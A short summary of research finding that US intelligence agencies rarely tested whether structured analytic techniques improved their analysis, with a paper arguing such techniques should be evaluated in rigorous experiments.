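Artner and colleagues found that US intelligence agencies did not routinely measure whether structured techniques improved their analysis, and that the few earlier studies had mixed results. In their small review, reports that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, which is useful but does not show that they were more accurate. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should test such techniques in rigorous experiments and stop assuming that an imperfect one is better than nothing.
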